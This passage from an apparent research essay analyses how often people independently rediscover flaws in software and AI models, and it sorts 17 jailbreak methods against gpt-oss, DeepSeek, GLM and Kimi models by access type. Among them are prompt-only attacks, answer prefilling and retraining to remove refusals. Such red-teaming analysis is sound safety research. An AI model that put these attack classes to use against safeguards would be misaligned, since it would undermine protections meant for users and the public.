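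The test also suggests that a fixed amount of searching finds more flaws when it is split among several models. Four runs of the best model found 65 flaws, while one run by each of the four best models found an average of 68. Twelve runs split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, about half the cost of the best model's four runs. The gain from mixing models was small and came from the models missing different flaws. A group of people with varied methods might likewise find more than an equal number who work alike.

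Companies with bounties could try the overlap method on reports they already have. Because those reports are confidential, they suit the method better than posts on a public forum, where people copy one another. A company would still have to publish the counts for outsiders to learn anything from them.

### How often people rediscover software flaws

Researchers have studied duplicate findings in software for longer than in AI models, partly because governments keep some software flaws secret for spying, which is riskier if somebody else is likely to find the same flaw. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Of these, 340 (12.7%) had been reported by at least two independent parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android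 and 3.5% for OpenSSL.

An earlier version of the study relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database. Many of those labels marked repeat reports by the same person or by Google's automatic testing system. Removing such cases and adding newly available records lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. AI jailbreak databases could have the same problem if one person's variations on a prompt are counted as separate discoveries.

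Herr and colleagues think their method misses many duplicates. They could count a second report only if it arrived before the fix became public, because people have little reason to report a flaw after that. Records are also incomplete. Two groups found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one.

A claim that people would have found a flaw anyway also needs a time limit, because others become more likely to find it as time passes. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* studied a private collection of flaws unknown to the software's makers. According to CyberScoop, others had discovered about 5.7% of them after one year and 40% after 14 years. Herr and colleagues found higher rates within a year, which they attribute mainly to differences in the kinds of flaw studied and the question asked.

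Studies disagree about whether people rediscover serious flaws more often than minor ones. The bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues figures showing a rediscovery rate of 16.9% for the most severe flaws and 28.1% for the next level down. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found the opposite in Chromium and Firefox. The duplicate rate for petrol bomb recipes may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for universal jailbreaks about biological weapons.

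AI tools appear to have made duplicates much more common. In the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that the project receives duplicate reports for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, as saying that duplicates now arrive daily and "never happened before". According to Tom's Hardware, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, blamed researchers running the same AI tools on the same code.

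These are maintainers' impressions rather than measured rates, but they point to a problem with overlap estimates. Two people using the same tool aren't really independent, so their lists of flaws will match closely and make the number of undiscovered flaws look small. The same would happen if two teams tested a model with FAR.AI's 67 mostly public techniques.

### Databases that record access

A public database of AI flaws would be the natural place to look for duplicates. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, including those of AI companies, US government agencies and public databases. The comparison covers, among other things, whether people reporting a flaw are asked what access an attacker would need to exploit it.

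The answer to that question doesn't show what access the finder used. Somebody could find a jailbreak with a model's gradients and correctly report that an attacker needs only a chat window, and the database entry would look the same as one for a prompt-only finding. Longpre and colleagues built their own reporting form, and its example report has fields for the attacker's access and for how the reporter detected the flaw, but the second is filled in only as "testing". Adding a field for the finder's access would be enough to separate the two kinds of finding.

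Pooling existing databases would also create false duplicates. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies share reports with competitors, so someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to report it to each of them. One person's reports to four companies could then look like four independent discoveries.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs *ATLAS* (2020), a public database of attacks on AI systems. It is the closest thing to a record of access. It breaks each case into steps and labels the kind of access the attacker had. The labels include API use, use of a product that contains the model, and full access, which MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* defines as white-box access.

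Of nine consecutive cases in ATLAS, numbers 9 to 17, seven have an API or product label, one has the label for full access, and one, a malicious software package, has no access label. In case 10, a team broke into a network, copied the model file, prepared its attack offline and then used the API to carry it out. Counting access labels would group this case with attacks that never touched the model's internals, although the other steps listed for it make clear what happened. Most of the nine cases involve older kinds of AI, such as face recognition and antivirus software, so the seven-to-one split is weak evidence about chatbots.

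### Sorting the findings by access

No database of these findings exists, so they have to be sorted by hand. In the tests compared here, which cover gpt-oss and models from DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, 17 methods got at least one model to comply with a third or more of harmful requests. Each team's method is counted once, however many models it worked on.

| Kind of finding | Methods | Number |
|---|---|---|
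| Prompt-only | Six on gpt-oss, four on DeepSeek models, and Cisco's conversation attacks on several developers' models | 11 |
| Control of the raw input format | One each on gpt-oss, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Weight-aided | A gradient search on gpt-oss | 1 |
| Weight-dependent | Retraining Kimi K2.5 and a smaller DeepSeek model | 2 |

Prompt-only findings make up about two thirds of the list. The three attacks that needed control of the raw format don't fit any of the three kinds, because they need more than ordinary prompts but don't need the weights. A stricter count might merge two of them, since FAR.AI broke V4-Pro and K3.1 Pro in the same general way, by writing the start of the model's answer.

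The order of the rows depends on what counts as a finding. Casper and colleagues found thousands of open-weight models that people had modified to remove refusals. If each modified copy were a finding, nearly all findings would be weight-dependent. But most of those copies repeat a known technique, so counting them measures how many people use the technique, not how many flaws they have discovered.

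The list also reflects what testers chose to try. Cisco and CAISI attacked open-weight models only with prompts, even when they had their own copies, and few teams reported how long they spent on each kind of access. The list may include eleven prompt methods because prompts are the best way to find flaws, or because most people started there and stopped when they succeeded. Chen and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, using prompts, the chat format and gradients on gpt-oss-20b. Their better prompt attack succeeded more often than their gradient attack, but they don't report equal hours for the two.

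Publication also affects the sample, since researchers have little reason to write up another routine removal of a model's refusals. Finders also report their own level of access, so someone who tested thousands of prompts on a private copy of the model might reasonably call the result prompt-only.

All 17 methods are jailbreaks. The largest gap in the list is hidden behaviours and backdoors, which access to the internals is more likely to help people find. The list, and any estimate based on overlap, would also miss flaws that no team had a real chance of finding.
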